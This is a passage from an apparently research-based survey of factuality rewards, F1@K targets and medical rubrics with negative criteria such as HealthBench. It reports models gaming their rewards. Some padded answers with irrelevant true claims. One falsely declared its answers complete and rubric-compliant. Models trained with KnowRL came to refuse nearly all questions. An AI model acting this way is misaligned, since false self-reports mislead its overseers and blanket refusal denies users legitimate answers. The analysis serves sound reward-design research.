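Amatya and colleagues found claims of this kind in answers scored with VeriScore. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. The grader accepted "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" as a supported claim. In another biography, the grader counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

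The researchers then had a language model remove irrelevant claims before scoring. The untrained model's F1@20 fell from 0.370 to 0.325 on biographies, and its F1@19 fell from 0.615 to 0.500 on general factual prompts. These drops probably overstate the padding. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

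The opposite problem appears when a question needs more than K facts. If a full answer to a patient needs 40 claims and K is 32, a model with 32 supported claims and no errors already has a score of 1. The other eight claims can't raise the score, and any chance that one is wrong lowers the expected score. The model therefore does best to write the 32 claims it is surest of, which may not be the most important, and it may leave out a warning that it is slightly less certain about. If the answer already contains errors, further supported claims raise the score slightly by increasing the share of claims that are supported, but an obvious claim raises it as much as a useful one.

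### Taking the target from other answers

Song and colleagues set K for each type of prompt to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for questions that ask for simple explanations and 11 for chatbot conversations. The method takes little work and avoids requiring as many facts in a chat answer as in an encyclopedia entry, but it doesn't account for differences between prompts of the same type.

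The median reflects what models write, which may be far from what readers want. If most models in the comparison pad their answers, K rises, and a model that answers briefly loses recall. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call preset targets "inherently brittle" for this reason. They argue that the right number of facts depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the user needs to know, none of which can be inferred from model behavior alone.

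K also depends on which models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues got a median of 5 claims per biography from twelve models, five of them variants of FAITH, and a median of 29 from a single model scored alone. They eventually fixed K at 20 so that adding one model would not change every other model's score.

Papers also differ on which claims to count when setting K. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, supported or not. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader, uses the median number of supported claims. This difference can double the break-even probability. If the example answer were the median answer, the first definition would set K to 20, and a new claim would need a 40% chance of being supported to break even. The second would set K to 16 and raise the required chance to 80%.

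F1@K adds little to precision when K is the median number of claims in the answers being scored. For an answer with exactly K claims, F1@K, 2S/(T + K), equals precision, S/T. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, set K this way to compare several automatic graders on fixed collections of answers. On biographies and history questions, each grader's average F1@K was within 0.02 of its average precision. For example, their own method gave a precision of 0.60 and an F1@32 of 0.59 on biographies.

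The two scores still give a model different incentives. The example answer scores 0.8 under both precision and F1@20, but adding a 21st claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than an 80% chance of being supported under precision, or more than a 40% chance under F1@20. Two measures can therefore give similar scores to existing answers but lead to quite different answers when used for training.

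### Checking against a known list

A target number is unnecessary if the developer knows exactly which claims the answer should contain. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) created such a task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* by extracting claims from existing answers and giving the list to the model with its instructions. In the full version of the task, the model must express every claim on the list and add no others. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that match the list, and recall is the share of the listed claims that appear in the answer.

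Each prompt now has its own K, the number of claims on its list. K averaged 12.5 for simple explanations and 50.5 for one set of biographies. A true claim that isn't on the list lowers precision and adds nothing to recall, so padding an answer with obvious facts no longer raises the score. Guessing doesn't help either, because the grader's criteria are visible to the model.

Models still made mistakes under these easy conditions. GPT-4o had the best average F1 of the existing models, 90.5 out of 100, but only 27.9% of its answers matched their lists perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.1. The researchers fine-tuned it on lists paired with good answers. They then removed random claims from the lists, had the model write new answers from the shortened lists, and trained it to prefer the answer that fitted the list it was given. Its average F1 rose to 91.0, and 28.0% of its answers matched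 their lists perfectly.

A model can still get a perfect F1 score by copying out the list of claims instead of writing a useful answer. He et al. tested this by joining the claims together and asking an evaluator model how well the result followed the original instructions. The evaluator gave the copied lists an average of 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for untrained Llama and 3.92 for the trained version. Scoring with F1 against a list therefore requires a separate check on whether the text does what the user asked.

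The score also depends on whether claims match the list, not on whether they are true. In one task, the researchers swapped the names of well-known people, so that the model had to write, for example, about Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. GPT-4o scored 74.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0, largely because it refused to write false biographies. Someone measuring factual accuracy would want the opposite ranking, though this one might suit a novelist.

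The method works for rewriting a document or reporting a fixed set of findings. It can't be applied directly to open questions, which still lack a list of the claims an answer should contain. For summaries and other tasks where only some of the supplied claims belong in the answer, He and colleagues dropped recall and scored only precision, which brings back the incentive to include only the safest claim.

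### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues try to build the missing list automatically. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). The program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

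With equal weights, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, one rated 2 on both has 0.5, and one rated 1 on both has 0. Leaving out the first lowers recall four times as much as leaving out the second.

This greatly reduces the reward for padding. Suppose the list for the example question has ten equally important facts and the answer covers five. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.8, so F1 is again 0.615. A true 21st claim that covers no listed fact raises the score by 0.003, compared with 0.026 under F1@32. A true claim that covers a new fact raises it by 0.074.

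However, guessing at relevant facts is rewarded even more than under F1@32. A guess that will either correctly cover a new fact or be unsupported raises the expected score if its chance of success is above about 14%, compared with 31% under F1@32. The threshold is lower because recall is measured against a list of ten facts instead of a target of 32 claims, so each success adds more recall, while an unsupported claim is penalized as much as before.

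Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact and a third set of varied prompts, first counting every fact equally. They conclude that models are better at precision than at recall. Their results support this on biographies and on the varied prompts, where GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

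Length alone also does not explain the scores on LongFact. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and had the highest recall, 44.4%, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini wrote about 38 claims and had almost the same recall, 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%. Its F1 was 36.8, against Gemini's 30.4. Models tended to cover the most important facts on the lists more reliably than the full set.

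The absolute figures may be unreliable. Precision on biographies was between 6% and 14%, whereas human annotators in 2023 had put ChatGPT's precision at 58% on biographies of the same 183 people. The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. The scores were probably low because the program checked every claim against one small set of documents retrieved for the whole question, which left many true claims without support.

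The same documents determine the list of wanted facts, so a poor search distorts recall too. The instructions for extracting facts also call for new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and discourage general statements. A patient may need a general statement that this step leaves out, and the importance ratings can't correct the omission because they cover only facts on the list.

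## Training models on claim-level factuality rewards

The effect of training a model on one of these scores depends partly on the training method. Some methods use the score only to choose the better of two answers or to sort answers into good and bad. Others, such as GRPO, use its exact value, so even one extra claim changes the reward.

### Ranking answers by precision

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used precision to rank a model's own answers. The model, Llama-2 70B, wrote four answers to each instruction that called for facts, and a checker with access to retrieved documents calculated each answer's precision, the share of its claims that were correct. The researchers paired the most precise answer with the least precise one, and discarded the pair if the model, acting as a judge, rated their overall quality more than half a point apart. They then used direct preference optimization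 (DPO) to make the model more likely to write the more precise answer in each remaining pair and less likely to write the other.

A 21st claim still needs an 80% chance of being supported to raise the example answer's expected precision. But when answers are ranked, the claim matters only if it changes which answer comes first or last. If the other three answers have precisions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the example answer ranks first with or without the claim.

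Training on these pairs alone raised the FActScore for biographies from 44.7% to 47.1%. Wrong claims fell from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 21.1 to 19.8. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions from a general benchmark, wrong claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 and correct ones rose slightly. A judge preferred this model to one trained on general quality in only 40.8% of comparisons. The full method uses both kinds of pairs and changes the earlier supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It scored 47.9% on biographies, 5.6 points above standard training, and won 51.2% of comparisons.

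The better answers in the training pairs have to come from the model itself. In a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues paired the model's own biographies with more accurate ones written using retrieved documents. Training on these pairs lowered the FActScore from 35.7% to 23.5%, apparently because the model learned to state the kind of detail found in the documents without knowing the facts. Training instead on ranked pairs of the model's own biographies raised the score from 35.7% to 41.6%.

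### Labeling answers by F1@100

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two answers. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as the model's own mean score. That would be more lenient for a weak model because some of its answers would always count as desirable.

To pass a threshold of 0.75, even an answer without errors needs more than 60 claims, and an answer with a precision of 0.8 needs about 71 supported claims out of 89. The example answer has an F1@100 of 0.27, so a 21st claim would not change its label. But near the threshold, a claim with a 50% chance of support is worth adding. A second label, given to each sentence, discourages such guesses because a sentence is desirable only if evidence supports all its claims.

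The formula printed in the paper calculates recall from all claims instead of supported ones. Taken literally, it would reward false claims, since adding 20 of them would raise the example answer's score from 0.32 to 0.40. This is probably a slip, because Huang and Chen say they follow SAFE, which counts only supported claims.

Amatya and colleagues report that Huang and Chen's published gain for Gemma 2B, a small open model, was 24.8 points of F1@100. When Amatya's team trained the model without the general preference data that the original recipe mixes in, its score fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen's own run without that data lost 0.4 points, so the gain seems to depend heavily on it. A larger model that Huang and Chen released improved on its starting point by 2.7 points. It made about as many claims as before, but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported ones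 rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

### Adding rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of GRPO on this reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's preference. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

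The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also favors longer answers of equal precision. At a precision of 0.8, the first term is 0.727 for ten claims, 0.762 for 20 and 0.780 for 40. Adding a claim with probability p of support raises its expected value when

(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1).

For the example answer, the break-even probability is 16/21, or about 0.76, compared with 0.80 for plain precision. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, a supported claim also adds 0.1 × log(18/17), or about 0.006, to the reward, which lowers the break-even probability to about 0.68. With λ at 0.01, the break-even probability is 0.75.

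In longer answers, each further supported claim adds less to the logarithm, but each claim also changes precision less. With a precision of 0.8 and λ at 0.1, the threshold therefore levels off at about 0.71 as the answer grows. Unlike the bonus in F1@K, this one does not stop at a target number of supported claims.

The judge's preference is meant to prevent padding, but it can add only 0.1 to the reward when μ is 0.1. Adding 16 obvious claims to the example answer raises the first term from 0.762 to 0.865, which outweighs the loss of the judge's preference. If λ is also 0.1, ten obvious claims are enough to outweigh it.

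Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted to having few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their later tests of different weights show the same tendency. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, with the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the untrained one:

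| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

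Training on the first term alone increased the number of supported claims rather than reducing answers to a few safe ones, but GPT-4o chose the untrained model's answers more often. Adding the small bonus for detail raised precision further, but GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers even less often. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. For the example answer, the break-even probability falls only from 0.76 to 0.75. This small change hardly explains eight more supported claims, so some of the difference may be chance.

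The main model was trained with no bonus for detail and a weight (μ) of 0.1 on the judge's preference. It gained 23.1 points in precision and made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model. The judge's preference helped in this test, even though its weight was too small to rule out padding. The evaluation used VeriScore, as the reward did, but with different models to extract and check the claims, and no human checked the results.

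### Rewards designed for short answers

Two other methods in the study by Amatya and colleagues were built for short questions with known answers. KnowRL, by Ren and colleagues, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. It also gives points for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning. If we count only the answer points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, when it answers, which is higher than the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds.

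In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. With the supervised stage and the learning rate described in the paper, it refused only about 0.2%, so the reward alone did not determine the outcome. They also tested the model that Ren and colleagues released, on 500 short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly as published, but its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

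*FAITH* (2026) estimates whether the model knows the answer to each training question and adds a description of that estimate to the question. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to take its own knowledge into account, while a separate model corrects its answers using retrieved documents. Amatya and colleagues' version of *FAITH* produced three-word biographies, but these already appeared after the supervised stage, where the example answers are only a few words long, so the later reward did not cause them. It did not lengthen them again either.

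### Five methods on one model

The published gains are hard to compare because the five methods use different models, data and scores. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of them and scored all the results with VeriScore, on 490 biographies and 248 instructions from Alpaca-Fact. "Filtered" is precision after a language model removed irrelevant claims:

| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | Filtered | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Precision | Filtered |
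|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 19.9 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 18.2 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 18.1 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 20.8 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 17.6 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

None of the four methods that still gave long answers significantly improved precision, and KnowRL significantly lowered it on biographies. Apart from an artifact of FAITH's very short answers, the only significant gain on these prompts was FactGRPO's small increase in filtered F1@20, described earlier. On two sets of short questions, no method improved significantly, and FactGRPO's accuracy on one of them, TruthfulQA, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%.

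Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, excluding FAITH. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which they attribute to its reward counting such claims as correct. But this was the lowest rate among the methods that gave long answers, and the highest was 46%. On biographies, the filter also removed 12% of the untrained model's supported claims, compared with 11% of FactGRPO's.

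Alpaca-Fact gives somewhat better evidence of padding, since FactGRPO lost 25% of its supported claims there, compared with 20% for the untrained model. But these figures don't establish that the reward caused the irrelevant claims. The ablations by Chen and colleagues are more informative because they change only the reward.

FAITH's score depends on how answers without claims are counted. Amatya and colleagues give them a precision of 0, which puts FAITH last on Alpaca-Fact with 0.101. Excluding these answers raises its score to 0.781, higher than any other model's precision in the table. The two figures imply that only about 13% of FAITH's answers contained a claim.

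The results also depend on the source used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The choice of evidence therefore partly explains the lack of improvement in the main comparison.

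### Limits of the reproduction

The comparison is better evidence about these particular training runs than about what the rewards could achieve. The researchers trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. For every method, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole model. They ran each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

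The FactGRPO runs also show little about what the reward would eventually encourage, because the model barely learned to increase it. In a 400-step run without the judge's preference, the average reward rose by only 0.014, and a second run with the full reward behaved similarly. Across the methods, the stage after supervised training changed precision and F1@K by less than three points, and none of these changes was significant.

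The FLAME run's supervised training used answers written by Llama-2 70B and by people, not answers from the 8-billion-parameter model itself. Lin and colleagues had designed the original method to avoid this kind of outside material, so the change could have hurt the run's accuracy.

Amatya and colleagues also retrained FLAME at its original size, using substitutes for the unreleased reward models. The retrained model scored 54.2% on biographies, 2.6 points above standard training, so the gain in accuracy at least partly held up. The claim that FLAME does not reduce general quality did not replicate, since the model won only 37.7% of comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. The substitute reward models may account for some of that difference.

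### Rewarding a checklist of known facts

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports large gains from a reward that measures recall against a list of facts. For each training question, the researchers have the untrained model write eight answers and keep the claims that Wikipedia supports. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims, leaving a checklist of facts that the model can state correctly at least some of the time.

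The reward has three main parts. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, and checklist precision is the share it gets right among the listed facts it addresses. The third part is the average truthfulness of all claims in the answer, estimated by a small model trained on the checked claims. The best mix tested gave recall and checklist precision a weight of 1/4 each and truthfulness 1/2. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format, and penalize excessive length.

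Suppose the example answer correctly covers five of ten checklist items and contradicts none, and the small model gives supported claims 1 and unsupported claims 0. Ignoring the smaller terms, a claim about something not on the list needs an 80% chance of being supported to be worth adding, as under plain precision. The threshold is lower for a guess at one of the missing items, at about 67% if a wrong guess contradicts the checklist. Padding still raises the reward slightly, because 20 obvious claims would add 0.05 to the truthfulness part.

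The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with no instruction training. On LongFact, the model's precision rose from 0.685 to 0.704 and its F1@64 from 0.637 to 0.733. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, its precision rose from 0.435 to 0.552 and its F1@32 from 0.511 to 0.568. F1 also rose in the versions of the model with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

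As expected of a precision reward, training on truthfulness alone raised precision on LongWiki to 0.724 but lowered recall with a target of 32 claims from 0.661 to 0.369. On LongFact, a judge preferred the resulting model to the untrained one in only 36.8% of comparisons, against 94.6% for the model trained on the full reward.

Much of the gain in F1 may come from making more claims. In separate runs that started from a model with prior supervised training, the researchers compared their checklist reward with FActScore plus a bonus for the number of claims. This simpler reward raised F1@64 on LongFact from 0.507 to 0.685, while the checklist reward reached 0.692. On Factory, a harder set of prompts, the simpler reward scored slightly higher, 0.247 against 0.242. The checklist reward did better on LongWiki, and judges preferred it more often.

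These gains don't contradict the results of Amatya and colleagues, who did not test this method. The two studies use different models, prompts and targets, and the checklist study trained all of its model's parameters. A model without instruction training may also have more room to improve. The closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already had that training. On LongFact, the checklist method raised that model's precision from 0.788 to 0.808 and its F1@64 from 0.531 to 0.747.

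Most of that last gain depends on the target of 64. Recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686, or from roughly 26 supported claims per answer to 44. With a target of 20, close to the ones Amatya and colleagues used, most answers would probably have had full recall before training. F1 would then have risen by a few hundredths at most, so a similar improvement could have looked small in their study.

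## Rubric criteria with negative points

Scores that count supported claims treat all false claims alike, whether the error is the wrong year for a drug's release or a recommended dose that is twice the safe one. A rubric can treat these errors differently with negative criteria, which subtract points when an answer meets them. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, uses them heavily.

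### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used these rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They quote one criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

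The grader is usually GPT-4.1. The score is

score = (total points of the met criteria, positive and negative) / (sum of the rubric's positive points).

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Suppose each of the ten criteria in the example rubric is worth 5 points, and an eleventh subtracts 8 points for recommending an unsafe dose. The example answer scores 25/50, or 0.5, but drops to 17/50, or 0.34, if it recommends an unsafe dose.

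The 3,474 questions that Agnoli and colleagues graded have 41,180 criteria. Of these, 28,962 (70%) describe content an answer should include. The other 12,218 (30%) carry negative points and describe content an answer should avoid.

### When a risky sentence pays

Suppose a new sentence has probability q of earning g points and probability r of triggering a penalty of l points. It raises the expected score when

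qg > rl.

For example, a sentence with a 20% chance of earning 5 points gains 1 point on average. If the sentence could also trigger an 8-point penalty, adding it raises the expected score only if the chance of the penalty is below 12.5%.

Rearranged, the rule gives a break-even probability of rl/g, or 1.6r here. The value of r depends on how the criterion describes the fault. The half-remembered starting dose has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the criterion penalizes any wrong dose, r is 0.5 and the sentence breaks even at an 80% chance of earning 5 points. If it penalizes only a double dose, which has a 5% chance of occurring, the sentence breaks even at an 8% chance. If no criterion mentions wrong doses, the threshold is zero, as under pure coverage.

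A criterion can also penalize padding. The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used include the example "Is overly verbose". But such a criterion deducts points only once, so after the grader has marked an answer as verbose, further padding loses no more points.

### A floor at zero

HealthBench reports scores between 0 and 1, although its formula can produce negative numbers. Descriptions differ on when negative scores are raised to zero. According to Agnoli and colleagues, a single answer can score below zero, and only the average over many answers is raised to zero if it is negative. The pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) raises each answer's negative score to zero before averaging.

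The first description is probably right, and a figure that Ravichandran and colleagues cite supports it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. If no answer could count for less than zero, almost all of its answers would have had to score zero, because even one answer in ten scoring 0.4 would bring the average to 0.04. Positive and negative scores more likely canceled out.

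Counting negative scores as zero changes comparisons between models. If one answer scores 0.6 and another −0.4, their average is 0.1, but it rises to 0.3 if the second counts as zero. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which makes the medical assistant they tested, and they took the other models' scores from OpenAI. If they scored Synduct's assistant with the printed pseudocode, the comparison favored it.

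A floor of zero on each answer's score would do more damage in training. In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant's answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The four criteria shown offer 25 positive points, so the answer scores −3/25, or −0.12. An empty answer would score −10/25, or −0.4. With the floor, both would score zero, and so would the assistant's answer if a dangerous instruction were added to it.

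Once an answer's total is below the floor, further errors don't lower its score. Suppose the assistant can add a sentence with a 10% chance of earning 10 points and a 90% chance of losing 10. Without a floor, the sentence lowers the expected score by 0.32. With a floor, it raises the expected score from zero to 0.028, because only the gain can change the score. And if all 16 answers in a GRPO group score zero, the model can't learn which of them was the most dangerous.

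Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on HealthBench conversations in *OPD Before RL*, using the same formula without a floor, so severe faults could make the reward negative. They compared ways of preparing a model for this training but did not vary the penalties, so their gains don't show what the negative criteria contributed.

### Penalties for leaving something out

Many negative criteria subtract points for an omission rather than an error. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for use in Japan, describes a rubric for a question about leg cramps. The rubric subtracts 10 points if the answer doesn't advise immediate care for cramps with severe pain or signs of a blood clot, and another criterion adds 10 points for the same advice. A second pair of criteria adds 9 points if the answer advises seeing a doctor about persistent cramps and subtracts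 9 if it doesn't.

These pairs score the same behavior twice, which encourages guessing. In the example, suppose that one of the five missing items is worth 5 points and that an answer also loses 5 points for omitting it. A sentence with a 20% chance of supplying the item now gains 2 points on average instead of 1. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score as long as the chance of the 8-point penalty is below 25%, twice the previous limit.

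The Japanese team deleted one such criterion, which took away 5 points if the answer didn't tell the user not to give a neighbor food or drink. In the hemophilia example, the two criteria overlap only partly. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences and takes away 10 if the answer never directs them to emergency care. Advice that comes later avoids the penalty but doesn't earn the points, so the two criteria also reward giving the urgent advice early.

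Penalties for omissions can outweigh all the points a model earns for completeness. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports an average of −0.223 on HealthBench's completeness criteria for LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model. Omissions can bring a score below zero only if the rubric deducts points for them. When a user with sickle cell anemia asked about pain relief, the model suggested common painkillers but did not explain how to recognize a pain crisis.

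Some omissions deserve a penalty. A chatbot that suggests painkillers for a possible heart attack without telling the user to call an ambulance has failed, however accurate the rest of its answer. The grading instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, are meant to limit penalties to omissions that matter. The grader must say what could go wrong because of each omission, ignore minor ones, and not mark a note down merely for being concise.

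### Credit for avoided faults

To include negative criteria in their own analysis, Mahmoud and colleagues converted HealthBench's scores. An answer earns a negative criterion's points by avoiding the fault, and the total in the denominator includes those points. If P is the sum of the positive points and N the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs, then

converted score = (points under HealthBench's rules + N) / (P + N).

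Suppose the example rubric has the 8-point penalty for an unsafe dose and a 5-point penalty for omitting one piece of advice that the example answer contains. P is then 50 and N is 13:

| Answer | HealthBench, no floor | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Example answer with an unsafe dose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Empty answer | −0.10 | 0.13 |

The empty answer scores above zero after conversion because it recommends no unsafe dose. But it gains no advantage over other answers to the same prompt. The conversion shifts and shrinks all their scores in the same way, so their order and the break-even probabilities stay the same. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so the original and converted scores would give the same training signal, as long as there is no floor.

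The conversion affects average scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.212 on HealthBench under the original formula and 0.474 after conversion. These figures imply that about a third of the points in the rubrics are negative, so an answer that originally scored zero would get roughly 0.33 after conversion.

The researchers' classifier put only 22.5% of HealthBench's weight on absence-based criteria, which concern errors or unwanted content. If a third of the points are negative, roughly a quarter to a third of those negative points must penalize omissions, because they belong to criteria about content that should be present. This estimate is rough because it uses averages across very different rubrics and relies on a language model to classify the criteria.

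Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026), in *WHBench*, attach both a reward and a penalty to each of 23 criteria. The benchmark has 47 questions on women's health. An answer gains 6 points if it contains no unsafe advice and loses 5 if it does. For a minor instruction-following criterion, it gains 2 or loses 1. Raw totals range from −58 to +92, and the final score is

(raw total + 58) / 150.

This formula turns the penalties back into ordinary weights. Passing the unsafe-advice criterion instead of failing it raises the raw total by 11 points, the same as awarding 11 points for a pass and none for a failure. The final score is therefore a form of coverage with larger weights for safety criteria.

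A well-formatted but dangerous answer could still score well, although the researchers say the penalties ensure it can't. An answer that fails only the unsafe-advice criterion scores 139/150, or 93%. If it also fails the criterion on unsafe omissions, it scores 130/150, or 87%. Both scores exceed the 80% the benchmark requires to call an answer correct, though a dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too.

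Models with similar total scores can fail safety criteria at very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, but 27.0% of Claude's answers failed at least one of these two safety criteria, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the main grader, which weakens the comparison. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers as a second judge, the two graders ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.916) but gave the same overall label to only 51.6% of answers.

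The main grader also treated each criterion as failed unless the answer clearly met it. For the criterion on unsafe omissions, this rewards spelling out every precaution. The clinicians who wrote the benchmark's reference answers used 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500.

### What happened when a trained model took HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench to test the model they had trained on medical rubrics without negative criteria. During training, its HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to a peak of 0.314 and ended at 0.308. The converted score rose from 0.474 to 0.545, then fell to 0.539. The average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

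With the HealthBench rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of the 718 prompts in the comparison, which excludes ties. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 57%. On a third of the prompts, they preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. With the original rubrics, this happened on 70% of prompts.

The negative criteria may have helped bring the two judgments closer, but they can't explain why answer quality fell less on HealthBench, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who rated answer quality did not see them. A more likely explanation is that the answers lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8 on the original prompts.

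HealthBench's penalties also failed to reflect much of the decline that the judges saw. When the judges rated answers without a rubric, their average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36 out of 7. But the model's satisfaction rate rose from 68.5% to 73.2% on criteria that check for errors and fell from 73.9% to 69.4% on criteria that forbid other specific content, so the combined rate barely changed. The model may have made mistakes that the physicians had not listed, or the grader may have overlooked some that they had listed.

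In another run, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model with the weaker grader, and its HealthBench score did fall, from a peak of 0.293 to 0.277, while the training reward kept rising. They do not say how much of the fall came from negative criteria.

### Faults that escape the penalty

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier for a rubric to list the facts an answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer could mislead. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, only 59% of the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded had a rubric that named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid.

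Some faults appear only after training begins. One of the models Wang and colleagues trained learned to state that its science answers were complete and met the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. Someone writing penalties for bad physics would have had little reason to foresee this. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. When the same grader marked those answers again, with instructions not to give credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

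Errors in the rubric can reverse a penalty. *JHealthBench-L* describes a HealthBench criterion that gave 2 points for a concise answer saying that an unknown mix of herbs can cure migraines. Earning those points required giving false medical advice until the Japanese team changed the score to −2.

A listed fault can also go unpenalized if the grader misses it. If the grader notices only 60% of unsafe doses, the expected penalty falls to 60% of its full value, and the sentence with a 20% chance of earning 5 points is worth adding at up to a 21% risk of giving an unsafe dose, instead of 12.5%.

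The wording of negative criteria makes such mistakes easier. The HealthBench grading instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, tell the grader to mark a good answer as "false" on a negative criterion. If the criterion begins with "fails to", the grader must decide whether it is false that the answer failed to do something. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on nasopharyngeal cancer, gives separate instructions for penalizing errors and omissions. The grader may mark an error only if it can point to the offending content, and an omission only if the required information is absent.

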